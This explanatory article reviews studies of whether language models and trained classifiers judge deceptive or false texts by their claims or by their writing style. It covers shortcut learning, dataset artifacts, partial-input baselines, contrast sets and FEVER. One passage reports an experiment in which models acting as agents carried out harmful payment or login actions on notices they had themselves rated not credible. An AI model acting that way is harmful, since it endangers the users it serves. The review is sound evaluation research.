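# Do safety-tuned models detect deception by content or by style?

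## What it means to detect deception by content or by style

Deception detection is the task of judging whether a text is false or meant to mislead. Courts need it for testimony, and newsrooms and social media platforms need it for news. People increasingly use language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, for this task. A model can judge a text by what it claims (content) or by how it is written (style), and a single verdict does not show which it used.

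The false report that cannabis oil cures cancer could be written sensationally, as "UNBELIEVABLE! Cannabis oil WIPES OUT cancer in patients who take it!", or in the style of a news agency, as "Cannabis oil eliminates cancer in patients who take it." If a model classifies the first as false and the second as true, the claim cannot explain the difference, because both versions make the same claim. Wu, Guo and Hooi (2024) describe a real case in *Fake News in Sheep's Clothing*. They trained RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, on articles labelled as real or fake news. It correctly flagged an article promoting cannabis oil as a cancer treatment, but classified two restyled versions of the same article as real.

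The inference holds only if both versions make the same claims. If the sensational version had also said that doctors were hiding the cure, a model could reasonably have judged it more harshly for that extra claim. A single changed verdict may also be noise. In *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?*, Lai (2026) took 249 true articles that DeepSeek-V3.2 had called fake and ran the identical prompt again. The label changed for 94 of them (38%), even at the setting meant to minimise randomness. An unchanged verdict is ambiguous too, because a model that flags every article about cannabis would flag both versions without assessing the claim in either.

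### Content, stylistic cues and shortcuts

*Content* here means what a text claims, plus the evidence and background knowledge that bear on whether those claims are true. A *stylistic cue* is a feature of the writing, such as tone, register, word choice or format, that can change without changing the claims.

A *shortcut* is a cue that predicts the right label in the available data but does not make the label right, so it fails when the data change. Many stylistic cues can serve as shortcuts, as can a topic or a publisher's name. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a small network that learned to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the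 same layout, but once the researchers controlled for position, it did no better than random guessing. It had learned where the shapes were, which nobody could have known from its earlier scores.

Researchers usually split one collection at random into training and test data, so any regularity in the collection, including a dataset artifact (a pattern created by how the data were collected), appears in both sets. Position and shape then predict the label equally well, and only test data that break the regularity can separate them.

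In *Truth over Tricks*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested misinformation detectors by using a language model to rewrite articles in a formal or informal tone, then reversing the pairing of tone and label between training and test. Across 16 datasets, the average accuracy of a detector built on the language model DeBERTa fell from 80% to 7%. On a two-way choice, 7% accuracy means the detector was systematically choosing the wrong answer, as one would expect if it had learned the tone.

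Accuracy barely changed for two general language models that the team prompted for a verdict. These models were never trained on the skewed data, so they had no chance to learn that shortcut. Their accuracy was also 54% and 59% to begin with, so they could be unaffected by style and still judge content poorly.

A *fine-tuned detector* is a model that researchers have trained on labelled true and false texts to give a verdict. A *prompted detector* is a general language model that gives a verdict on request, without training on the detection task. Most prompted detectors are also *safety-tuned models*, which means that after pretraining them on very large amounts of text, their developers trained them further to be honest and avoid harm, for example by rewarding answers that human raters or another AI model preferred. RoBERTa had no such training, so its failure on the cannabis article shows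 that style can mislead a detector, but not whether style misleads a current chatbot.

### Labelling a falsehood, repeating it and acting on it

"Resistance to misinformation" can mean at least three things. A model may label a false claim as false when asked whether it is true. It may decline to accept or repeat the claim during another task, such as answering a question that assumes it. A model with access to tools, such as those for payments or messages, may also refrain from acting on the claim.

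Wan's team found by accident that a Llama 3 model often refused to rewrite false articles in the voice of a young or elderly author, on the grounds that the passage contained misinformation. Either the claims or the tone could have triggered these refusals.

A model that can label a message as deceptive may still go along with it. *Beyond Belief* (Kanaan, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier studies in which models reinforced false premises despite having the relevant factual knowledge, and its own experiment found a similar gap between models' judgements and their actions. Five models read 196 false notices about payments, login details or schedule changes. Each model rated a notice's credibility on a seven-point scale, then received a user's request to act on it and a set of simulated tools. For notices a model had itself rated 3 or lower, the rate of harmful action ranged from 27%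 (Gemini-3.6-Flash) to 99% (Qwen3-14B).

In the same experiment, the researchers tested style by adding recognisable scam cues to 395 notices while keeping the content and the requested action the same. The average credibility rating fell by 0.96 points, but the rate of harmful actions fell by only 4.8 percentage points. The effect of style therefore appears sizeable when measured by ratings but small when measured by actions.

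This is partly because the users in these trials explicitly asked for the action. When they instead forwarded the notice and asked the model to handle it appropriately, harmful actions fell to 54% of their former level. Leaving out the rating question made harmful actions 15 percentage points more common on average. Studies therefore need to measure labelling, repeating and acting separately, and the order of the questions can change the result.

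### Where the idea that lies sound different comes from

People have looked for signs of lying in the wording of statements since antiquity. Sporer and Masip (2023), in *Millennia of legal content criteria of lies and truths*, trace this search up to the nineteenth-century jurist Mittermaier, who trusted witnesses more if they could give the smallest side details of an event.

The version that reached computer science comes from the German psychologist Udo Undeutsch and from work on child witnesses in contested cases of sexual abuse. Blandon Gitlin, Pezdek and colleagues (2009) describe the *Undeutsch hypothesis* as the claim that an account based on memory of a personal experience will differ "in content and quality" from one based on fabrication or imagination.

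Iffland, Volz and Gubi-Kelm (2024), in *Proposing immersive virtual reality scenarios for validating verbal content analysis methods*, explain that "quality" covered vividness, a setting in time and place, conversations that fit the situation, and things a liar would tend to leave out, such as admitted gaps in memory. The reasoning is that a truthful witness remembers a particular episode, with its odd and irrelevant details, while a liar has to build the story from general knowledge of how such events usually go and wants to look competent while telling it.

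Psychologists later turned the hypothesis into a list of 19 criteria called Criteria-Based Content Analysis. It works to a degree. Iffland and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which its hit rate was almost 70%, with 30% false alarms.

Sensational language is not one of the criteria. Most of them belong to content as defined above, since removing a reported conversation from a statement, for example, reduces what it asserts.

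The hypothesis changed on its way into fake-news research. Potthast, Kiesel and colleagues (2017), in *A Stylometric Inquiry into Hyperpartisan and Fake News*, describe the route, from forensic tools for assessing testimony to software for detecting deception in text, and from there to style-based detection of fake news, which they contrast with fact-checking. Zhou and Zafarani (2018), in *A Survey of Fake News*, restated the hypothesis as a difference in "writing style and quality", although they also warned that such theories concerned deceptive testimony and not news. *Fake News Early Detection* (2019) cites Undeutsch as grounds for representing an article's style by how often each word occurs in it. (Such a count registers "cancer" as readily as "unbelievable", so it mixes topic with style.)

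Little of the original reasoning applies to false news. Someone who invents a news story isn't describing an event from their own life, but a reporter who writes a true one usually isn't either. Whether false news sounds different from true news is an empirical question, and if it does, there must be some other reason.

### When style is good evidence

Despite its doubtful origins, style gives useful information to a reader who cannot check the facts. Suppose that 60% of false articles are sensational and only 20% of true ones are. The *likelihood ratio* of a sensational style is then 60/20, or 3, meaning that a false article is three times as likely as a true one to be sensational. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a sensational article is false equal the odds before seeing its style multiplied by this ratio. Even odds of 1 to 1 become 3 to 1, which is a probability of 75%.

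These figures are invented but not unrealistic. Potthast and colleagues studied 1,627 articles from nine publishers that BuzzFeed journalists had fact-checked shortly before the 2016 US election. About 97% of the false or partly false articles came from hyperpartisan (extremely one-sided) publishers, compared with 36% of the mostly true ones, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 2.7 for a hyperpartisan source.

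A classifier based on writing style identified hyperpartisan articles fairly well, with an F1 of 0.78. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of target articles a classifier finds with the share of articles it flags that are correct.) But separating fake from real news by style alone gave an F1 of only 0.46. False articles were a minority of the collection. Even among the hyperpartisan articles that made factual claims, 61% were mostly true, so a judge who rejected all of them as false would usually have been wrong.

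Strong evidence about the facts should also outweigh a ratio of 3. For example, if a reader already knows that cannabis oil does not cure cancer, the exclamation marks add no information about whether the claim is true.

### When the ratio collapses

The more serious problem is that writers can change the ratio by changing their style. If people who write false articles tone down their prose until only 20% of those articles are sensational, the same share as among true ones, the ratio becomes 1 and style does not help distinguish false articles from true ones. If the share drops further, to 10%, the ratio is one half, and a sensational article is more likely to be true than false.

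A judge who keeps the old weight now errs in both directions. Starting from even odds, the judge still puts the probability that a sensational article is false at 75%, when it is now 33%. For a sober article, the judge still says 33%, when the probability is now 53%. The second error is probably worse, since most of the falsehoods are now in sober prose.

Sporer and Masip quote two-thousand-year-old advice from the Roman orator Quintilian on how to make a fiction believable. They call knowledge of the cues to deception "a two-edged sword" because it helps liars as well as those who want to catch them. Writing a believable fiction now takes much less effort. *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* (2026), a survey, describes many studies in which general-purpose models produced fluent, news-like falsehoods with minimal human effort. Wu and colleagues needed only a one-line instruction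 to have a model rewrite an article in the style of CNN.

Language models also remove any traces that lying leaves in a human author's prose. Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *The Limitations of Stylometry for Detecting Machine-Generated Fake News*, found that style could show who had written a passage but was a poor guide to whether it was true. A style-based detector could spot a single machine-written sentence inside a human-written article with high accuracy. When the researchers made news articles false by adding or removing a total of two negations, the detector's accuracy was 53%, barely better than chance.

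### Crossing facts with style

A test that separates the influence of content from that of style has to vary them independently. Combining true or false facts with a sober or sensational style gives four kinds of article, or cells. If a model responds only to content, its verdict changes with the facts but not with the style, and the reverse is true if it responds only to style.

All four cells are necessary. A model that calls everything false would score well on false articles in either style, and only its errors on true articles would reveal the problem. Wu and colleagues came close to the full design by rewriting real news in the style of the *National Enquirer*, a tabloid, and fake news in the style of CNN.

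Sober prose may not always make a model more likely to trust a true article. When Lai had 50 true entertainment stories rewritten as hard news, the share that GPT-5.2 labeled fake rose from 22% to 32%. This is only weak evidence that the effect can reverse, because the sample is small and the labels can change on a rerun.

Few models are likely to fit either pure pattern. Geirhos and colleagues point out that a network learning to discriminate between categories will use any feature that works on its data, and nothing in that process favors a good feature over a convenient one. A language model's training text contains medical facts about cannabis, along with many sober articles that are true and lurid ones that are not. Both the facts and the link between tone and truth can plausibly affect the same verdict, with style counting for more where the model knows less. A model might then judge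 the cannabis story almost entirely on content but rely heavily on tone for a report of an event that happened after its training data ended. The useful question is therefore how much each influence counts for a given model on a given kind of text.

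## Choosing the labels and checking the data for giveaway cues

To test a detector, researchers need texts whose correct labels they already know, and those labels depend on what "deceptive" means. Suppose a blogger sincerely believes that cannabis oil cures cancer and writes an article saying so. A fact-checker would label the article false, but a psychologist who studies lying would label it honest because the blogger believes it. A researcher who labels whole websites might label everything on the blog unreliable, including the articles that are correct.

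A model that does well under one of these definitions can do badly under another. Each kind of label also leaves different cues in the data, and a model can learn those cues without learning to detect deception.

### Labels from fact-checkers and publishers

Many studies of fake-news detection, including the one by Wu, Guo and Hooi, use the PolitiFact, GossipCop and LUN datasets. The first two are named after fact-checking websites, and Shu, Mahudeswaran and colleagues released them together in 2020 as FakeNewsNet.

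PolitiFact's journalists rate political claims, so its labels depend on what an article asserts, which makes it reasonable for testing whether a model uses content. But the journalists tend to check striking claims that are already spreading, often about the same few politicians, so a model may learn to associate certain names and topics with the label "fake".

GossipCop has a more obvious problem. The website rated celebrity stories and mostly published debunkings, which left the researchers short of true stories. They added articles from E! Online, an entertainment news site they considered trustworthy. A model that recognised E! Online's house style could therefore identify many of the true stories without knowing anything about the celebrities.

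LUN, short for Labeled Unreliable News, labels each article according to its publisher. Rashkin, Choi and colleagues assembled it in 2017 from news agency reports and from sites that publish satire, hoaxes or propaganda. Detection studies often merge satire, hoaxes and propaganda into a single "fake" class. This puts jokes from *The Onion* in the same class as attempts to mislead, and it labels a propaganda article fake even if every sentence in it is true. A model can score well by telling comedy from agency prose, without being able to recognise a false claim.

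### Labels based on what the writer believes

Fact-checkers' labels don't record whether the writer meant to deceive. For *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?*, Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger (2025) built three collections of texts, called DeFaBel, in which the label depends only on whether the writer believes the claim. An argument that the Earth is flat counts as honest if the writer thinks the Earth is flat, and as deceptive if the writer thinks it is round.

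The team started with 30 questions that a survey had shown people disagree on, such as whether camels store fat or water in their humps. For the first German collection, participants wrote a persuasive argument for an assigned statement, then reported whether they believed it. This produced 1,031 texts, 643 of them deceptive.

With this design, people who argue for a claim may come to believe it, which would make the label wrong. To guard against this, participants in a second German collection (968 texts) and an English one (804) first chose the statement they believed most strongly out of ten, confirmed the choice and gave their reasons. They then wrote one argument for that statement and one for its opposite. Every topic therefore appears equally often in both classes, and the topic alone cannot reveal the label. To raise the stakes a little, the researchers promised a bonus for convincing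 arguments and told participants that their texts would appear in a public forum.

Psychological theories predict many differences between honest and deceptive language. Lying takes mental effort, so liars should write shorter and simpler texts. They should also say "I" less often to distance themselves from the lie. The Undeutsch hypothesis implies that they should give fewer details of time and place. Velutharambath and colleagues measured more than 50 such cues and calculated how strongly each correlated with the label.

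No correlation was statistically significant in any of the three collections, and none exceeded 0.09 in either direction. A correlation of 0.09 accounts for less than 1% of the variation in the label.

The same analysis of four older English collections did find significant cues, but they were inconsistent. In one set of opinion essays, the use of "I" had a correlation of 0.30 with honesty. A dictionary-based score for "authenticity" was associated with honesty in two sets of opinion essays, and slightly with deception in a set of one-sentence truths and lies.

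Some of this contrast comes from sample size. The one-sentence collection has 7,168 texts, so even a correlation of 0.04 was significant there, while 0.09 was not significant in the much smaller DeFaBel collections. The confidence intervals for the largest DeFaBel correlations reach about 0.16, so cues as strong as the 0.30 for "I" are very unlikely in this kind of text, but weak ones are still possible.

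Trained classifiers did little better than the individual cues. When the researchers fine-tuned RoBERTa on the English arguments and tested it on topics it had not seen, its accuracy was 53%. A German counterpart reached 55% on the second German collection. On the first, where most texts were deceptive, it labeled every text deceptive.

### Truth bias and its reversal

Velutharambath and colleagues also asked general language models to judge whether texts were honest or deceptive, and told them that the author's intention mattered more than factual accuracy. The models showed a strong *truth bias*, a tendency to judge most statements honest whatever they say. On the larger part of the English collection, GPT-4o-mini recognised 87% of the honest texts and 12% of the deceptive ones, while Qwen2.5-14B recognised 99% and 2%. Half of the texts were honest, so both models were right about 50% of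 the time.

Larger models had the same bias. With a more detailed prompt, GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B each caught 12% of the deceptive texts in a held-out set of 150.

Asking a model to reason step by step before answering changed the direction of the errors in the smaller models. Mistral-7B went from calling 14% of the honest English texts deceptive to calling 90% of them deceptive. Its accuracy only fell from 48% to 47% because it now also caught most of the deceptive texts. Llama-3.1-8B shifted in the same direction, but by less. The effect was largely absent in the two larger models. GPT-4o, for example, called 11% of honest texts deceptive without step-by-step reasoning and 8% with it.

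It is hard to tell what the models were responding to. Mistral-7B labeled four arguments about camels honest, and in its explanations it praised the accuracy of texts claiming that humps store fat and of one claiming that they store water. In those cases, it seems to have assessed neither the writer's intention nor the facts.

The authors suggest that the task itself removed the usual cues. A person who has to write a convincing argument uses the same techniques whether or not they believe the conclusion, so a liar and a debater may sound alike. The participants also had little to lose, so the results may not carry over to cases such as lying to the police about one's own actions.

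Labels based on the truth of specific claims also suit a study of content and style better than belief labels do, because a model could judge content perfectly and still get belief labels wrong. For example, knowing that camels store fat in their humps does not reveal whether the writer believed it.

### How well people and prompted models detect lies

People are poor lie detectors too. In a 2006 meta-analysis, Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo found that people correctly classified 54% of statements overall, with 61% accuracy on truths but only 47% on lies. A language model that scores in the mid-50s is therefore about as accurate as an average person, and has a similar bias toward judging statements true.

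Markowitz and Levine (2026), in *Theory-Guided Deception Detection*, tested whether giving a model research on lying improves its accuracy at detecting lies. They used seven theories, four language models and 700 statements, including hotel reviews, court testimony and interviews with students who denied cheating. Every prompt described the core principles of one theory. In half of the trials, the model also received six passages retrieved from that theory's main publications. Accuracy was 54.5% with the passages and 54.6% without them.

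The choice of theory had a small effect on accuracy, which ranged from 50.9% to 58.8%, but a very large effect on whether models erred toward trust or suspicion. Models judged 88.1% of statements truthful when the prompt described truth-default theory, which holds that people are usually honest and usually believe each other. They judged 32.2% truthful when it described the verifiability approach, which says that liars avoid details others could check.

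A theory that helped on one set of statements could mislead the models on another. On one set of cheating interviews, accuracy ranged from about 30% to 73% depending on the theory. At the low end, the models detected a real difference between the lies and the truths but interpreted it backwards.

Every prompt named a theory, so the experiment did not test how the models would do without one. Its results, like Mistral-7B's on DeFaBel, show that overall accuracy can hide opposite kinds of error.

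### What rewriting reveals about a trained detector

Trained classifiers often appear to detect deception much better than people or prompted models. *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues, 2026) cites a meta-analysis in which 3,653 trained models averaged 74.4% accuracy. The paper's own experiment suggests that such accuracy can depend heavily on wording.

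A classifier trained on Hippocorpus, a collection of personal stories that people either remembered or made up, was right 78% of the time. The label has yet another meaning here, because Hippocorpus was designed to study memory and imagination, and researchers later began to treat its invented stories as lies.

Human participants and the language model Llama 3.3 then tried to fool the classifier by rewriting stories it had classified correctly with high confidence. They had to keep the meaning and roughly the same length, and got up to ten attempts, with feedback after each.

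| Rewriting task | Success rate, humans | Success rate, Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Make an invented story read as true | 52.7% | 90.6% |
| Make a true story read as invented | 52.2% | 4.2% |

People could push the classifier in both directions, but Llama 3.3 could push it only towards "true". This happened even when the researchers asked for a plain paraphrase and did not mention deception. A single rewrite made the classifier label 35.4% of the invented stories as true, but only 0.8% of the true stories as invented.

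Some of these changes would probably have happened anyway, because the experiment used only stories with extreme scores, and extreme scores tend to move back towards the average. Pfründer and colleagues also attacked only one classifier. Still, the paraphrasing result points to a risk in building datasets. If a language model has edited the texts in only one class, a detector can learn to recognise the editing. Any summarising, translating or cleaning should therefore be the same for both classes.

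### Hiding the part that decides the label

The simplest check for giveaway cues is a *partial-input baseline*, a classifier trained on only part of each item, which should not be enough to determine the label. If the classifier still clearly beats guessing, the data contain a giveaway cue.

The classic example of giveaway cues comes from natural language inference, where a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. In 2018, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the second sentence alone. Without the first sentence, it should have done no better than guessing, which gives about 33%, but it was right about 67% of the time on SNLI, a widely used dataset.

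The cause was how crowd workers wrote the sentences. They saw a photo caption and had to write a sentence that contradicted it. A quick way to do that is to use a word like "nobody" or "no", so such words became a sign of contradiction. Researchers later found a similar problem in the fact-checking dataset FEVER, where a model could often guess the verdict from the claim alone.

For news articles, the equivalent is to train on the headline, the publisher's name or the opening line alone. The choice of classifier matters because a large language model might identify a false headline using facts it learned in training, which would be a legitimate use of content. A simple word-counting model has no such facts to draw on, so if it succeeds, giveaway cues in the dataset are the more likely explanation.

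A dataset can contain giveaway cues even if a partial-input baseline fails. Suppose false articles tend to have headlines that share few words with their text. Neither the headline nor the text alone would reveal the label, but a model given both could use the mismatch without checking any claims.

### Training a classifier on style alone

A second check removes the content and keeps the style. Researchers reduce each article to features such as sentence length, punctuation, readability and the frequency of function words like "the" and "but", and train a classifier on those numbers. Its accuracy shows how well a model could classify the articles in this dataset without using what they claim.

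In their study of hyperpartisan news, Potthast and colleagues used features such as short sequences of letters and parts of speech, readability scores and the share of quoted words. They dropped rare words and sequences, which would mostly have reflected the topic. They also tested the classifier on publishers that were not in its training data, so that it could not succeed by recognising a particular outlet.

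Their F1 of 0.78 for hyperpartisan articles means style was a strong cue to that label. The 0.46 for fake news is harder to interpret, because F1 depends on how common the target class is. If one article in five is fake, a classifier that flags every article finds all the fakes but is right only 20% of the time, which gives an F1 of 0.33. Reports of style-only scores should include a trivial baseline like this one.

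Velutharambath and colleagues ran what amounts to the same check on six collections. They trained a logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, on the linguistic cues and compared it with a fine-tuned language model that read the full text. These are the accuracies on held-out texts:

| Collection | Linguistic cues only | Full text |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion essays, larger set | 74% | 78% |
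| Opinion essays, smaller set | 59% | 62% |
| Plans for the coming week | 62% | 70% |
| One-sentence truths and lies | 58% | 72% |
| DeFaBel, English | 50% | 53% |
| DeFaBel, second German collection | 53% | 55% |

On the larger set of opinion essays, the cues alone came within four percentage points of the full text. A high score on that collection is therefore no evidence that a model understands the essays. (Some of the cues count words about particular subjects, such as movement or thinking, so they are not purely stylistic.)

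For the one-sentence statements, by contrast, the full text adds 14 points. Many of these statements are about checkable facts, and Mistral-7B reached 71% on them without training on the task, so world knowledge may well explain part of the gap.

Prompted models can pick up a dataset's regularities too if the prompt includes examples. On the larger set of opinion essays, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy rose from 66% to 76% when the prompt included labelled essays similar to the one it was judging. On the English DeFaBel texts, the same method raised it only from 47% to 49%. Researchers who want to know what a model does by default should first test it without examples.

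### Reversing the link between cue and label

The first two checks show that a cue is available, but not whether a given detector uses it. Researchers can find out by training the detector on data where the cue goes with one label and testing it on data where the cue goes with the other.

The reversed-tone test by Wan and colleagues is part of TruthOverTricks, a larger suite built around this idea. The suite covers 16 datasets, including PolitiFact and GossipCop, and seven detectors: two prompted language models (Mistral and Llama 3), two classifiers built on BERT and DeBERTa, and three detectors that use methods meant to reduce reliance on misleading cues.

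The suite first covers cues already in the data. The team used separate classifiers to sort the articles by sentiment, by subjective or neutral style, by topic, and by perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a language model. They then selected articles so that each cue's link with the label was reversed between training and test. As a control, they trained each detector on a random selection of the same size.

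The perplexity cue clearly affected the DeBERTa detector. Its accuracy fell from 79% to 26% on GossipCop, from 83% to 42% on Pheme (a collection of rumours from Twitter), and from 97% to 77% on PolitiFact.

These figures are rough because few articles met the conditions. The GossipCop test set had 43 articles and the PolitiFact test set had 35. For style, two of the datasets had test sets of two articles each. On one of those, DeBERTa's accuracy rose from 50% to 100%, a difference of one article. The team also reported the best of five runs, so all of the scores are somewhat higher than a typical run would give.

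The second part of TruthOverTricks avoids the shortage by creating the cues. Llama 3 rewrote every article in several ways, for example with positive or negative sentiment, formal or informal language, or simple or complex words. The researchers then paired the versions with the labels one way for training and another way for testing. The table gives average accuracy across the 16 datasets.

| Cue added by rewriting | Mistral, prompted | Llama 3, prompted | BERT, trained | DeBERTa, trained |
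|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original articles) | 54% | 59% | 78% | 80% |
| Type of general rewrite | 53% | 55% | 17% | 11% |
| Sentiment | 52% | 53% | 9% | 19% |
| Tone | 54% | 56% | 9% | 7% |
| Word choice | 54% | 57% | 7% | 6% |
| Author's age | 55% | 54% | 73% | 75% |
| Author's gender | 53% | 54% | 74% | 74% |

The three detectors designed to resist misleading cues did little better than BERT and DeBERTa. Excluding the age and gender cues, their accuracy fell to between 7% and 23%, depending on the cue.

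The age and gender results are a useful control. Llama 3 was told to write as a young or an elderly person, or as a man or a woman, but three human judges could not tell the versions apart. They nearly always could when the versions differed in tone or word choice. Detectors failed where rewriting had added a visible cue and held up where it hadn't, so rewriting alone is less likely to have caused the failures. Researchers also need to confirm that a cue is present before they treat a detector's stability as evidence that it doesn't rely on that cue.

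Further tests suggest that the detectors had learned the cue. DeBERTa became better at recognising positive and negative sentiment in unrelated texts after training on false and true articles that differed in sentiment, even without sentiment labels. On a dataset about vaccines, its accuracy rose as the researchers added training articles with the same pairing of sentiment and truth as the test set, and approached 100% when all the training articles had that pairing. The trained detectors also became more confident as their accuracy fell, so a user could not have spotted the problem from their confidence scores.

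For the BERT and DeBERTa detectors, the team left the language models unchanged and trained only a small classifier on top of them. Full fine-tuning might give different results. The setup is also deliberately extreme, because the tone always matches the label, which doesn't happen in ordinary datasets.

### Data with few cues to exploit

Another option is to build a dataset in which style is unlikely to differ between true and false statements. Wan and colleagues built two such datasets from existing collections of questions and answers. They used grammar rules to turn each question and its correct answer into a plain statement, such as "The last time anyone was on the moon was in December 1972." For the false version, they applied the same rules to a plausible wrong answer supplied by a language model.

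The detectors were only slightly better than guessing on these statements, although the trained ones did well on ordinary benchmarks. Much of their usual success may therefore come from cues other than the facts. But small models also may not contain the relevant facts, such as when people last visited the moon. Researchers would have to test the same models on the facts directly to distinguish between the two explanations.

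Training on one dataset and testing on another takes less work, and it can expose accidental cues because these often differ between datasets. When the team did this with DeBERTa, its accuracy dropped sharply. Such a drop suggests that a model relied on accidental cues but doesn't prove it, since the topics and the meaning of the labels usually change too. The team's remedy was to rewrite articles to remove the cues before training and testing, which is a training method rather than a check on the data.

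### Why stable accuracy proves little

The two prompted models barely reacted to any of the added cues, but this is weak evidence for Wan and colleagues' conclusion that they are robust. The models were never trained on the skewed data, and they were only a little better than guessing. In a balanced dataset, a model that answered "true" to everything would score 50% under every condition and would look perfectly robust.

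The researchers' averaging could also hide an effect of style. Each score for tone combines two test sets, one in which the false articles are formal and one in which they are informal. A prompted model that trusts formal prose more might score 39% on the first set and 69% on the second. Its average would be 54%, which a model that ignored tone might also score. The published averages can't distinguish between these two models, but separate results for each combination of truth and tone would.

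## Building test pairs that change the facts and keep the style

Researchers can vary the facts and keep the style by using two versions of a text, one true and one false, that differ by only a few words. A model that relies only on tone will give both the same verdict.

Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) turned this idea into a general procedure in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*. A *contrast set* is a group of test items made by slightly editing an existing item so that the correct label changes but little else does.

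### How to build a contrast set

The procedure starts with an ordinary labeled test item. An expert, ideally one of the people who built the dataset, makes the smallest edit that changes the correct label, and may make several such edits to the same item. Someone else then judges the new versions to check their labels. Finally, the model labels every version in the group, which consists of the original item and its edited versions. The model's *group consistency* is the share of groups in which it labels every version correctly.

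The edits have to be small because a large one might remove the shortcut along with the fact. Suppose false articles in a dataset often mention a certain politician. If the editor changes only a date, the name stays but the label changes, so a model that relies on the name will get one of the two versions wrong. Gardner and colleagues also advise editors not to look at a model's answers while editing, because the edits would then target that model's quirks.

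For most of the ten datasets they tried, an edit took one to three minutes, or 17 to 50 hours for 1,000 items. They tested models that were at or near the best of the time, with these results on four of the datasets:

| Task | Original items | Edited items | Whole group right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a film review positive or negative? (IMDb) | 93.8% | 84.2% | 77.8% |
| Does an argument support a claim? (Perspectrum) | 90.3% | 85.7% | 78.8% |
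| Yes/no questions about a passage (BoolQ) | 86.1% | 71.1% | 59.0% |
| Is a sentence true of two pictures? (NLVR2) | 76.4% | 61.1% | 30.1% |

The edited items were not much harder for people. On the film reviews, human accuracy was 94.3% before editing and 93.9% after.

A failure on a contrast set is more informative than a pass. Editors can't write every possible edit, so a model may pass while relying on a cue that happened to change along with the facts.

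### Item accuracy and group consistency

Take a short news report: "Apollo 11 landed on the Moon on 20 July 1969. 'The Eagle has landed,' Neil Armstrong told mission control. Michael Collins did not walk on the surface. The crew brought back about 22 kilograms of rock and soil." An editor could make four false versions of it, each with one change:

| Edit | Original | False version |
|---|---|---|
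| Date | on 20 July 1969 | on 20 June 1969 |
| Quantity | about 22 kilograms | about 42 kilograms |
| Negation | Collins did not walk | Collins walked |
| Attribution | Neil Armstrong told | Buzz Aldrin told |

All four have the same tone and format as the original, and nearly the same length.

Suppose a model is tested on four false versions of each of 100 such reports and gets 320 of the 400 right, an item accuracy of 80%. Its group consistency, the share of reports for which it gets all four versions right, depends on where the 80 errors fall. If the errors are independent, the expected group consistency is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. If they all fall in the same 20 reports, perhaps because the model's training data didn't cover those events, group consistency is 80%. If the model misses the attribution edit in 80 reports and makes no other mistakes, group consistency is 20%. Researchers should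 therefore record the type of each edit and report accuracy by type, as Gardner and colleagues recommend.

The score for each group must include the true original, because otherwise a model that called everything false would get all 100 groups right. With five items per group, a model with 80% accuracy and independent errors would have a group consistency of 33%.

A model's errors are often far from independent. The BoolQ groups contain almost five edited items on average, and if every group were that size, independent errors would give a consistency of about 17%. The model actually scored 59%, so its errors were concentrated in certain groups.

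### The FEVER case

FEVER is a large fact-checking dataset from 2018. A model reads a claim and some evidence from Wikipedia, then decides whether the evidence supports the claim, refutes it or is insufficient. In *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) trained a BERT classifier on the claims alone. It was right 61.7% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. NSMN, a leading system that also read the evidence, scored 69.7%.

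This happened because crowd workers wrote the false claims by altering true ones, often adding a negation. In the training data, refuted claims contained 83% of the occurrences of "did not", 87% of "refused to", 88% of "failed to" and 90% of "yet to", even though only about 20% of all training claims were refuted.

BERT might instead have known the facts, since its pretraining data included Wikipedia. To check this, the team trained an older type of classifier twice, once with word representations learned from large amounts of text and once with random ones. Accuracy was 57.3% with the learned representations and 54.1% with the random ones, so knowledge of the world probably explains only a small part of the result.

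The team then built a *symmetric test set*, in which every claim appears once with supporting evidence and once with refuting evidence. For each original pair of claim and evidence, they wrote a second pair that stated a contrary fact, and then combined the two:

| | Evidence says Tim Roth is English | Evidence says Tim Roth is American |
|---|---|---|
| Claim: "Tim Roth is an English actor." | Supported | Refuted |
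| Claim: "Tim Roth is an American actor." | Refuted | Supported |

They did this for 239 original pairs, which made 956 pairs in total. A model that reads only the claim can't score above 50% on this set, because each claim appears with both labels. Two people who labelled 285 of the pairs agreed with the intended labels 94% of the time.

On FEVER's ordinary supported and refuted claims, NSMN was right 81.8% of the time and BERT 86.2%. On the symmetric set, their accuracy fell to 58.7% and 58.3%.

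Giveaway phrases may not explain the whole drop. Some of the new evidence is invented, and a model trained on text that says Tim Roth is English may reject the claim that he is American even when the evidence supports it. Such a model would be using content, but from its training data instead of the evidence provided.

Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay (2021) reduced this problem in *Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence* by building most of their dataset, VitaminC, from real Wikipedia edits. They found about 107,000 edits that changed a fact, such as an update of Prius sales from 4.7 million to 5.264 million. Where possible, annotators wrote one claim that only the old sentence supported and another that only the new one did. They also avoided copying exact phrases and figures, because supported claims would otherwise share more words with the evidence than unsupported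 ones.

A model trained on FEVER changed its verdict in only 56% of cases when the evidence changed to contradict its first verdict. Adding VitaminC to the training data raised this to 86%.

### When the same model writes the truth and the lie

An editor who changes one word leaves the author's style almost intact. Another way to hold style constant is to have a single language model write both the true and the false text. Schuster and colleagues did this in their stylometry study. They trained one detector, Grover, separately to identify the author of a text and to judge whether the text was true, then compared how well it did each task.

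| Task | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Human or machine: does a news article end with one machine-written sentence? | 95% |
| Human or machine: who wrote the answer to a question about a news article? | 83% |
| True or false: is a machine-written answer correct? | 71% |
| True or false: has someone changed 2 negations in a news article? | 53% |
| True or false: has someone changed 10 negations? | 65% |

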